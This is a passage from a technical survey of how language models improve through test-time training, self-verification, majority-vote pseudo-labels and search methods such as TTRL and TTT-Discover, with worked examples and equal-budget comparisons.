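### Transfer between questions

If a model samples four answers to each of 100 similar questions in a first round, each with p = 0.05, it gets at least one correct answer on about 18 of the questions. Training on those correct answers may also help with the other 82, even though every sample for them was wrong.

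Suppose training raises the solve rate on the remaining questions to 0.2. Four more samples then solve 59% of them, bringing the total to about 67 questions after eight samples each. The frozen model with a perfect verifier would solve about 34. Even a small increase above 0.05 would put the trained system ahead, but it would fall behind if training lowered the rate.

Transfer from easier problems can also help a model that starts with no successes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their base model never solved. They tried methods with denser rewards, incentives for varied answers, and better ways of crediting individual steps, but the model still didn't learn. When they added easier examples to the training set and left the algorithm unchanged, the model eventually solved the original task. Official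 code was unavailable for several of the failed methods, so the comparison relies partly on the researchers' own versions.

Expert iteration also depends on transfer. The search finds strong moves in individual positions, and the network applies what it learns from them to other positions. In Hex, this method avoids the problem of pools with no correct sample, because every game has a winner.

### A theory of easy-to-hard training

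Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, ask when repeated training on a model's own correct answers is guaranteed to help. In each round, the model answers n questions, an exact check removes the wrong answers, and training fits the model to the rest. With unlimited samples, one round would make every answer correct whatever the starting accuracy, which doesn't happen in practice. The theory therefore works with a finite number. For right-or-wrong scoring, its guarantee for one round is

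new accuracy ≥ 1 − (Z/α) × √(2 log(|Π|/δ) / k)

Here k is the number of accepted answers, Z is the average chance that a question yields one, and α is the lowest such chance for any question. Training could produce |Π| different models, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that one of these models reproduces the filtered answers exactly, and that every question has a nonzero chance of yielding an accepted answer. The guarantee gets stronger as k grows and weaker as α shrinks, so a few questions that are almost never solved weaken it.

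To follow several rounds, Liu and colleagues assume that all but a small share γ of the questions have solve rates above a fixed fraction of the average. If current accuracy is x, the guarantee for the next round is then

F(x) = 1 − γ − A/√(x − B)

where A and B shrink as the number of questions per round grows. With A = 0.2, and B and γ small enough to ignore, a model that starts at 10% has successive guarantees of 37%, 67%, 76% and 77%. The early gains are large because a better model produces more accepted answers for the next round. Below about 4% or above 77%, the formula no longer guarantees an improvement. These figures are lower limits on accuracy, so the model may do better.

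The second theorem compares two schedules with the same number of questions. One moves from the easiest level to the hardest, with one round at each level, and the other uses an even mixture of the levels throughout. The easy-to-hard schedule has the better guarantee if there are enough questions and the levels differ moderately in difficulty. The order hardly matters if the levels are too similar, and if they are too far apart, success at one level helps too little with the next.

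The theorem assumes this transfer by requiring the ratio of accuracies at neighbouring levels to stay within fixed limits for every model near the starting point. For example, if accuracy at the first level is never more than 1.32 times accuracy at the second, a model that reaches 90% on the first must score at least 68% on the second, even before it trains on the second. The theory shows how much transfer helps, but experiments must determine whether it occurs in a given set of questions.

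The experiments broadly agree with the predictions. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on a synthetic shortest-path task, its accuracy declined if the questions were too easy and sometimes collapsed if they were too hard. On GSM8K, three rounds of training with 2,400 questions per round raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.5% to 30.7%, while rounds of 600 questions lowered it to 23.5%. On the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, a mostly staged schedule beat the fixed mixture by 17 points on one type of arithmetic problem, but a fully staged schedule scored 6.6 points below the mixture on finding nearest integer roots.

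The GSM8K baselines are suspiciously low. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct starts at 6.1%, far below Meta's own figure, so some of the measured gains on this benchmark may be repair, as in the VDS-TTT experiments.

### Learning from failures

A wrong answer is informative if the system can avoid giving it again. Suppose a question has 20 equally likely answers, one of them right, so p = 0.05. Twelve independent samples include the right answer only 46% of the time, because some repeat earlier mistakes. A system that never repeats a rejected answer finds the right one within twelve tries 60% of the time.

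The gain is much larger when one mistake dominates. If the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the right answer 5% of the time and other wrong answers 5% of the time, suppressing the common mistake raises the solve rate from 5% to 50%. The system can suppress that mistake without having seen a correct answer.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 7,500 MATH problems and only the model's wrong answers. Each update lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong answer and redistributes the difference among the alternative tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. The trained model outperformed the base model on three sets of test problems at every pool size from 1 to 256. Training only on correct answers raised pass@1 but made the model's answers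 less varied, so it did worse than the base model for pools larger than eight.

Since the test problems were new to the model, the experiment combines learning from failures with transfer. The method also relies on the model's existing preferences, because suppressing a mistake mostly promotes other mistakes if the correct answer has almost no probability. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write plausible but wrong solutions.

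One of the methods Chow and colleagues propose also pushes probability away from wrong answers. It trains the model to produce at least one correct answer in a pool, so the model doesn't need to be right on most attempts. Their training raised Gemma 2B's pass@32 on MATH, which is the perfect verifier's score, from 60.0% to 67.0%.

Incorrect solutions can also improve the verifier. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator on its correct solutions and a verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. Three rounds of 16 samples per training question gave better results than one round of 48. The generator was better in later rounds, so its mistakes were harder for the verifier to spot and more useful as training examples.

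### Graded and stepwise feedback

If a model gets each step of a five-step solution right with probability 0.2, it gets the whole solution right with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. A system that checks only finished solutions needs 3,125 tries on average, or 15,625 steps. A system that checks each step and repeats it until it is right needs five tries per step on average, or 25 steps in total.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. If a model gets each symbol right half the time, a system that checks only whole strings needs an average of 2^D × D model calls to produce one particular string of D symbols, while a system with a perfect step checker needs an average of 2D. For 20 symbols, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

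A step checker supplies more information than a final-answer checker. In this proof, it accepts a partial string exactly when some continuation would make it correct, which a check of the final answer cannot establish in advance. The reduction in attempts does not require training, since a frozen model with the same step checker would also solve the five-step problem in 25 attempts. A trained system that uses stepwise feedback should therefore be compared with a frozen model that has the same feedback, because outperforming selection with a perfect final-answer checker may only reflect the extra information.

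Graded feedback can start training when right-or-wrong feedback can't. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports programming tasks on which no sampled program passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the model something to learn from, though by the end of this phase fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Training then switched to a right-or-wrong reward, and pass@k eventually rose by nearly 100 percentage points. Prakash and Buvanesh found that denser rewards were not enough on their graph task. The results may differ because a program that passes more tests is often closer to correct, while a longer path through a graph may lead to a dead end.

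### Building on earlier attempts

A frozen model can also improve on independent sampling if it sees its earlier attempts, because the text in the prompt changes the probabilities of its next answer. Suppose a model writes each answer in one of ten equally likely styles. One style is right half the time, and the other nine never are. The overall solve rate is 0.05, so independent sampling needs about 20 attempts on average. If examples in the prompt steered the model into the right style, the average would fall to two.

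Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) base a proof on this picture in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*. They treat the model as a mixture of policies (ways of answering) and assume that earlier answers in the prompt shift the mixture towards the policies likely to have written them. In the worst case, parallel best-of-N needs roughly 1/p samples, where p is the best answer's overall probability. The lower limit on samples for sequential methods depends instead on that answer's probability under the policy most likely to produce it, and is smaller whenever the policies differ.

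Their method adds an answer to the prompt only if a reward model scores it above a threshold, and finally returns the highest-scoring answer. Let P be the number of samples that parallel best-of-N needs, S the lower limit for sequential methods, and B the number needed to collect enough high-scoring examples. If P is no larger than B, the sequential method has no advantage. Otherwise, apart from logarithmic factors, it needs

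S + √(B × (P − S))

samples. With P = 10,000, S = 100 and B = 400, this is about 2,090, or roughly a fifth of the parallel budget. The formula counts calls to the model and ignores the extra cost of reading longer prompts.

The proof requires high-scoring answers to be clearly more typical of the best policy than of the others. It also requires graded scores, because with right-or-wrong scoring the first answer to pass the filter is already correct and cannot be improved.

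In experiments with two small Qwen3 models on five mathematics and science benchmarks, the filtered method consistently beat best-of-N with the same number of samples and the same reward model. On three of the benchmarks, the other methods gradually caught up at large budgets. Keeping every earlier answer in the prompt, good or bad, was slightly worse than best-of-N on the easier MATH-500 problems but better on the harder ones. The filtered method and best-of-N both used a practical verifier, so the results don't show that the filtered method beats perfect selection.

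Reasoning at greater length is another way to build on earlier work. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with many short ones on a graph problem, in which the model must decide which of two points is connected to a starting point. In one version, the graph consists of two separate paths of length L with shuffled labels. An algorithm that looks up one point's neighbours at a time can always find the answer in L − 1 look-ups. With fewer than about L/2 look-ups, it does no better than a coin toss, and neither does a majority vote over any number of such short attempts.

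The result concerns voting. A perfect verifier would do much better here, because with only two possible answers, a few random guesses almost always include the right one. Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained small models to write out the path they had found, so that a verifier could check it and a lucky guess would not count. With this check, making up for slightly shorter attempts took many more of them. Reinforcement learning on the same problem gradually lengthened the models' chains of reasoning, which is one way training can achieve what a practical number of extra short samples can't.

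## How can a model improve when no ground truth enters the training?

TTRL trains a model on majority votes among its own answers, without checking whether the votes are right. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no calculation on a set of data can add information about anything outside it. A TTRL run starts from the model's weights, the questions and some random numbers, so the trained model can't contain more information about the correct answers than those did. Where any improvement could come from is therefore not obvious.

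Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but argue that the model lacks computation rather than information. The number 8,051 determines its factors, so writing them down adds no information, but finding 83 × 97 takes more work than checking it with one multiplication. Similarly, a language model may give a high score to a good answer that it seldom produces, and training can make that answer common.

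### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. It trains a model to give more probability to the responses that the model itself scores highest. The score could come from asking the model to judge its own work, but their theory uses a simpler score, the probability that the model gave the whole response before sharpening. This probability is quick to compute for a given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known fast method works for every model.

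The simplest sharpening algorithm is a form of best-of-N. It samples N responses to each question, keeps the one that the original model considers most probable, and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses. The training succeeds if, on all but a share ε of questions, the new model gives the original model's most probable response with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples this takes depends on a coverage coefficient:

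C = average over questions of 1 / (the original model's probability for its most probable response)

With probability at least 1 − ρ, the algorithm succeeds with a total number of samples proportional to

C × log(|Π|/ρ) × log(1/δ) / (δε²)

where |Π|, as in the theory of easy-to-hard training, is the number of models that training could produce, one of which must reproduce the best-of-N responses exactly. For a fixed δ, no method that samples and scores the same number of responses for every question can do much better in the worst case. A variant that decides question by question how many responses to draw gets past this limit, and its cost grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

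The base model must therefore already produce the response it scores highest reasonably often. This condition is hard to meet for long texts. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole response appears about once in 38,000 samples. Huang and colleagues also prove a version with weaker coverage requirements, and they analyse a reinforcement learning method that explores beyond the base model's usual responses. The number of samples that method needs depends on how well learning from some responses generalises to others, instead of on C.

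The guarantee concerns the most probable response. If that response is wrong, successful sharpening makes the model give that wrong response reliably. In tests on seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 responses beat greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 combinations and did worse in the other 18.

Sharpening can still raise a model's single-sample score above the score for perfect selection from N samples when N is small. In the ten-question example, suppose the correct answer is the model's most common one on the four questions with a solve rate of 0.9 and the three with 0.3, but not on the rest. A model sharpened to always give its most common answer would score 0.7 with a single sample, which is above the 0.665 for perfect selection from four samples but below the 0.811 for sixteen. The sharpened model would produce only solutions that the original could already produce.

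This kind of sharpening is itself limited to the accuracy of a majority vote with unlimited samples. TTRL's trained Qwen models beat a majority vote over 64 samples from the initial model, so training probably helped in other ways too, such as by transferring improvements between questions or by teaching the models to finish their answers before the token limit.

### The generation–verification gap

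Whether a model can improve by judging itself depends on how much its judgements would raise the quality of its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define this as the generation–verification gap. For a generator G and a verifier V,

gap(G, V) = J(G reweighted by V's scores) − J(G)

where J is average accuracy. If V only accepts or rejects, reweighting means discarding the rejected answers. Suppose three of five answers to a question are right and the verifier accepts two right ones and one wrong one. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points. For self-improvement, G and V are the same model.

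The formula for the false-positive ceiling also gives this gap. For a question with solve rate p, the gap is tp/(tp + f(1 − p)) − p, which is positive exactly when t is greater than f. A model that judges poorly can therefore still have something to learn from its own verdicts, as long as it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, drawing 128 answers per question. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, had no positive gap for nearly every verification method. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. With suitable verification methods, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew steadily with pretraining compute. The table shows two other tasks, trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku.

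| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.06 | 0.7% | −0.09 |
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

On trivia, a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either, so judging its own answers adds almost nothing at any model size. A sudoku solution is easy to check in principle, but only the largest models could check one. Filtering its sudoku answers by its own judgement would nearly triple the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

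### Why self-improvement levels off

Training a model on the answers it accepts makes it produce more answers of that kind. The remaining mistakes are increasingly ones it can't tell from correct answers, so selecting by its own verdicts helps less. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models repeatedly on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. The 7B and 14B models gained more in the first round than the gap could account for. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the models learning to follow the required answer format, so this part of the gain didn't come from better reasoning.

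Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the levelling off with two equations. Let U_s be the solver's uncertainty, the average negative log-probability of a sampled response, and U_v the same quantity for the response that the model selects from N samples. With G = U_s − U_v,

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

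where α is larger than β. Both uncertainties fall fast while the gap is wide and slow down as it narrows. The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and the solver's uncertainty falls in total by

α(G₀ − b/k) / (α − β)

where G₀ is the initial gap. If α is twice β, b is zero and the gap starts at 10, the solver's uncertainty falls by 20 and the verifier's by 10. The solver gains more than the initial gap because the verifier improves as well, but the total gain is still finite.

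Exponential curves closely fit ten epochs of Phi-4-mini training (R² above 0.9). This is limited evidence for the equations, because many processes that level off fit such a curve, and Sun and colleagues assume the equations instead of deriving them from how networks learn. Uncertainty also falls when a model becomes sure of a wrong answer. Accuracy did rise in these runs, from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, but it was measured on the questions used for training.

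### Where outside information enters

A separate reward model has learned from labelled or human-judged answers, so its scores bring in information that the generator may never have had. The data-processing inequality then applies to the two models combined, and the generator alone can end up with more information than it started with. VDS-TTT, for example, uses no answer key for the test questions, but the reward model's training in mathematics shapes every pseudo-label. Calling the result "self-improvement" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the generator judged itself.

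Filtering a model's answers can raise accuracy much more with a better judge. In experiments by Song and colleagues, filtering the answers of Qwen-2 0.5B raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.4 points when the model judged itself and by 24.9 points when the 72-billion-parameter model judged them. When the small model judged the large model's answers, filtering lowered the large model's accuracy by 4.1 points.

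A stronger model's answers help less when the student already scores nearly as well as that model. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected training answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Compared with training on self-selected answers alone, this raised MATH scores by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it raised Phi-4-mini's score by 0.1 points and lowered Llama's by 0.8. Both models had already passed 88% on GSM8K without DeepSeek-V3's answers, and DeepSeek-V3 itself scored 91.2%.

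TTRL uses no trained judge, so it comes much closer to a model improving on its own. Labels can still influence such a result through the experimenter's choice of settings. Zuo and colleagues report that the sampling temperature and the number of passes over the questions can determine whether a run succeeds, and a user without an answer key would have to choose both correctly in advance.

### Why wrong majority labels can still teach

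When TTRL began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. A reward can be correct even when the label is wrong, because wrong answers often differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 7, the majority vote picks 12, and another sample answers 30. That sample gets a reward of 0 because it disagrees with 12, and 0 is the correct reward because 30 is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

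When a question's label is wrong, only two kinds of sample get the wrong reward: correct answers, which make up a share p of the samples, and answers that match the label, which make up a share q. The rewards for that question are therefore right for a share 1 − p − q. If 37% of labels are correct and 92% of rewards are right overall, p + q must average about 13% on the mislabelled questions. That fits the scattered answers in the data, where the most common answer made up only 16.6% of samples on average.

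The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the frozen model was wrong about 87% of the time. A rule that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. The few wrong rewards can also have the most influence on the update. Suppose that, of 32 answers, four match a wrong label, two are correct and 26 are wrong in other ways. The rewards are 81% accurate, but GRPO gives each of the four a weight of +2.65 and each of the other 28 a weight of −0.38. The update strongly promotes the wrong label and pushes down the 26 other mistakes, which may help, but it also pushes down both correct answers.

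Scattering therefore explains why a wrong label spoils few of the rewards, but it explains less well why the model improves. Much of the improvement probably comes from the model learning from correctly labelled questions and applying what it learns to the others. TTRL also takes a new vote after each update, so another answer can easily overtake a wrong one that leads with only a sixth of the samples. However, label accuracy rarely rose above 50% during the run, so many labels stayed wrong throughout.

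### When the majority itself is wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in labels chosen by majority vote. Sampling noise occurs when the most common answer in a finite pool of samples differs from the answer the model is most likely to give. Majority bias occurs when the model's most likely answer is itself wrong, which more samples can't correct.

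They analyse questions with two possible answers. If the solve rate is p and the pool has m samples, the vote disagrees with the model's true majority with probability at most

exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

For p = 0.6, this limit on the chance of a wrong majority vote falls from 28% with 64 samples to 0.6% with 256. For p = 0.4, the same figures limit the chance of a correct majority vote, so extra samples make a wrong label more likely. When a question has only two possible answers, all wrong samples agree, so a wrong label rewards every wrong sample and no correct ones.

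Answers to AIME problems can vary much more than answers to multiple-choice questions like those in GPQA. This may be one reason TTRL tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME but lowered it on GPQA. It isn't the only reason, because TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's GPQA score from 48.1% to 53.0%.

Wrong answers don't stay scattered if the model learns to give the same answer in most samples. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. The share of samples giving the most common answer rose towards 100%, but the labels stayed almost entirely wrong and accuracy fell to zero. Across five models and six benchmarks, three of 30 TTRL runs collapsed, as did 11 of 30 runs with RENT, which rewards the model's confidence. These counts use each run's final checkpoint, not its best.

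The paper's own method makes more cautious updates on questions where the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of the 30 combinations, but it collapsed with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. A close vote indicates sampling noise, but no method can detect from the votes alone that a confident majority is wrong.

### Preserving minority answers

Agreement can also end the learning early, because GRPO provides no training signal once all the answers to a question agree. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its pass@1 and pass@16 on those problems both finished at 16.7%, so it always solved five problems and never the other 25.

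EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but adds a reward for novelty. Answers that match the majority earn between 0.5 and 1, and valid answers that disagree with it earn between −1 and −0.5, so agreement always counts for more than novelty. Within each range, the reward rises the more an answer's reasoning differs from that of the others, as measured by a separate model that turns texts into vectors. EVOL-RL also encourages randomness in token choice and lets rare, well-rewarded answers gain probability faster.

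On AIME 2025, the accuracy of TTRL's 16-way vote rose early in training and then levelled off. With EVOL-RL it rose for longer and settled at a higher level with each of the three training sets. More accurate votes give later updates better labels. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the pool still contained a correct answer when the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, that share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL.

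Training on AIME 2024 changed the model's pass@1 on the unseen AIME 2025 problems from 5.5% to 4.6% with TTRL and to 17.1% with EVOL-RL. EVOL-RL's gain depended mostly on encouraging randomness and on the faster gains for rare answers. Removing these separately lowered the score to 6.6% and 8.1%, respectively, while removing the novelty reward lowered it only to 15.9%. The novelty reward mattered more when the model was trained on MATH-500, where removing it lowered the score from 16.1% to 11.1%. Between steps 40 and 105, EVOL-RL's answers grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens on average while TTRL's shrank slightly, so some of the gain may come from more computation per answer.

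### Collapse with correct rewards

Training can collapse even without wrong labels. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming using REINFORCE, a simple method that raises the probability of an answer according to its reward. An automatic code grader supplied the rewards, so ground truth did enter the training. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin attributes the fall to over-optimisation, in which the model narrows around patterns that earned rewards and loses broader programming skills.

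That run used a single random seed, but the rise and fall recurred across several seeds in chains of ten 20-step training stages. REINFORCE finished these chains with an average pass@1 of 11.8% and GRPO with 20.7%. Both algorithms lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a stage. Keeping the best checkpoint from each stage and shortening the next stage raised REINFORCE's final score to 22.2%, averaged over three seeds.

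Such a rule needs a reliable measure of accuracy to find the peak. A self-training system has only its own votes or verdicts, and in the AIME 2025 collapse, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell to zero. The danger is therefore greater without ground truth, though correct rewards don't remove it.

### Stricter self-checking

A model can also judge its own answers more carefully before training on them. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) start from Qwen3 models already trained extensively in reasoning. They take mathematics, science and programming questions from a public collection and discard the supplied answers. The model writes up to eight solutions per question, then checks each for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness. It repeats each check up to five times, and a solution enters the training set only if it passes every time.

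Requiring several verdicts to be unanimous can turn a lenient judge into a strict one. Suppose each verdict accepts 98% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones. Fifteen independent verdicts would unanimously accept 74% of the right solutions but only 3.5% of the wrong ones. Verdicts from one model share many mistakes, so the real filter is weaker. Requiring unanimity also discards good solutions, and with few candidates per question, the strictest settings sometimes left too little to train on.

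With eight solutions and five repetitions, Qwen3-4B gained 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on another competition, HMMT. The abstract reports a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics, but this is the sum of the two gains, and their average is 8.35. The reported gains of 11.1 points in science and 8.3 in programming also cover two benchmarks each and may be sums too. The filter was essential in programming, where training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse.

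The test problems were separate from the training questions, so the model learned something that transfers. Gains were smaller and less consistent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that small models are poor at judging their own answers. Lee and Liang used scores on labelled benchmarks such as AIME 2024 to choose which checkpoints to test, so ground truth helped to select the final model, though the training data contained none.

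## Does training still win when both sides draw the same number of samples?

The trained systems in the earlier comparisons drew many more samples than the frozen models they beat. TTRL samples 64 answers per question for each vote, but its published averages prove only that it beats the frozen model's pass@N at N = 2 and N = 3, not at larger N. After t rounds on pools of two, a VDS-TTT model has used at least 2t + 1 samples per question, including its final answer, so pass@2 is too easy a target.

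An equal-budget comparison gives both sides the same total and counts the samples used for training. Suppose a system draws M samples for a question at solve rate p, trains on them, and draws the remaining N − M at a new rate p′. With an exact check, it fails only if every sample fails, which has probability

(1 − p)^M × (1 − p′)^(N − M)

where p′ is the rate that training produces after M failures. The frozen model fails with probability (1 − p)^N. The trained system therefore wins exactly when p′ is higher than p. If it learns only from right-or-wrong results on this one question, p′ equals p after M failures, which is the single-question limit again.

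### What the sample count leaves out

A trained system also has to compute its weight updates. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026), drawing 320 samples from a frozen model on a programming task took 42 minutes, and drawing the same number with one training update took about 60. The difference can be larger in long runs. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight updates with written notes that a frozen model reads. This cut arithmetic operations by 83–85% and running time by 48–58%, so training needed about six times the computation and twice the time.

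A method that shows the model its earlier attempts also has to process that text for every new sample, and the text may leave too little room in the context window for the answer. Both sides usually make the same number of verifier calls when a program scores each candidate once, but some methods make extra model calls to analyse errors or summarise lessons, and these don't count as samples.

Comparing methods at equal sample counts can also understate the benefit of training, because the trained model may be useful on later questions. Suppose training takes as much compute as drawing 12,000 samples and raises the solve rate on similar new questions from 0.05 to 0.3. With an exact check, four samples from the trained model succeed 76% of the time, and the frozen model needs 28 samples to match that. Training then saves 24 samples per question, so it makes up for the initial 12,000 after 500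 questions. A system that trains on one problem and then discards the model doesn't get this benefit.

### TTT-Discover

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, ran a large equal-budget test of this single-problem kind. Their method, TTT-Discover, tries to find one exceptional solution, so the average quality of the model's answers doesn't matter. It needs a program that scores solutions on a scale, for example by running time. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and training adjusts only low-rank adapters. Each of the 50 steps works as follows:

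1. The system picks eight starting solutions from an archive of earlier ones.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each, 512 in total.
3. The scoring program runs every attempt, and the results go into the archive.
4. One update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

A TTT-Discover run uses 25,600 samples and costs about $500. The update weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is the attempt's reward, divided by the average e^(βR). With β = 50, an attempt whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gets 148 times the weight. GRPO's weights rise only in proportion to the reward, so a small improvement on a record would barely increase an attempt's weight. TTT-Discover adjusts β for each starting solution because improvements shrink as the search goes on.

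The system picks the starting solutions s with the highest values of

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward reached so far from s, and P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher in the archive. n(s) is the number of times the system has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c is a constant. The rule favours good solutions but also returns to those the system has rarely built on.

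The baseline is the best of 25,600 independent samples from the frozen model. Since the scoring program selects that sample, its score is the best-of-N score with a perfect verifier at that N.

| Problem | Best human result | Frozen model, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel on H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Same task on A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
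| First autocorrelation bound (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Erdős overlap bound (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| AtCoder contest 39, points (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58, points (higher) | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Denoising of blood-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

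A kernel is a small program for a graphics chip, and this one performs a matrix operation from the protein-structure system AlphaFold. In the three mathematical problems, the model writes code that constructs a step function that proves a bound on an unknown constant. The Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size and find how evenly the differences between their members can be spread.

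TTT-Discover beat the frozen model on every row, but the margins varied widely. On the H100 kernel, the frozen model's best program took nearly four times as long as the best human program, while the trained system's took 15% less time than the human one. On the Erdős problem, the frozen model alone beat the 0.380924 reached by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. Independent sampling accounts for three eighths of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve, and the rest of the method for the other five eighths.

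### Weight updates or earlier solutions?

Unlike best-of-N, TTT-Discover changes the model's weights and lets the model build on earlier solutions. A frozen model can also build on earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two effects on the H100 kernel, keeping the sample budget fixed. The table gives the best running time in microseconds, measured with their own timing program.

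| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weight updates | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Weight updates alone made the best kernel only 1.5% faster. Reusing earlier solutions alone made it 2.6 times as fast, and adding weight updates to reuse made it a further 1.7 times as fast. The updates were valuable only when combined with reuse, probably because a highly optimised kernel takes many successive changes and a model can't easily make them all in one answer.

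The form of the update also mattered. With reuse, ordinary training for average reward reached 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than no training. Keeping β constant gave 1,484. These are single runs on one problem, so the exact factors are uncertain, but the difference between 5,274 and 1,203 is too large to dismiss. Much of the gap between TTT-Discover and best-of-N therefore does not come from training.

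### Frozen models that keep notes

The same model with frozen weights has since beaten both of TTT-Discover's mathematical records. Liu and colleagues kept TTT-Discover's archive and selection rule but switched off the weight updates. Instead, the model periodically writes notes on its search. Some notes record practical lessons, such as how to avoid a programming error, and others describe ideas that raised a score. In half of the new attempts, the model is told to apply one of these ideas to a particular earlier solution or to try a new idea.

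| gpt-oss-120b | Archive only | Archive and weight updates | Archive and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |

The notes also beat weight updates with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and in ThetaEvolve, a second framework that combines search with training. Anyone can check a record construction, so the record is valid even if the run was lucky. The evidence is weaker as a comparison of methods, because the figures for weight updates come from the original papers instead of new runs, and the notes' lead on the Erdős problem is only 0.000014.

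Repeated runs vary by more than that. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran TTT-Discover three times with Qwen3-8B and averaged 0.380995 on the Erdős problem, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 0.380932 for the same model. Run-to-run variation may also explain why the archive alone did worse on this problem than independent sampling, which reached 0.380906.

Feng and colleagues compared three methods at a nominal 25,600 samples each: best-of-N, TTT-Discover, and SimpleTES, which keeps the model frozen while refining several lines of attempts and reusing their history. TTT-Discover beat best-of-N on all six mathematical problems with both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. With the smaller model, it also beat SimpleTES on all six, but narrowly, as SimpleTES achieved between 83% and 97% of TTT-Discover's gain over best-of-N. With the larger model, training beat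 SimpleTES on five problems and lost on the sixth, finding matrices with large determinants. SimpleTES was clearly better at denoising with the smaller model, scoring 0.712 on one dataset, compared with 0.647 for TTT-Discover.

Training thus beats independent sampling consistently on these problems, but its advantage over a good frozen search is small and sometimes negative.

### A counterexample on KernelBench

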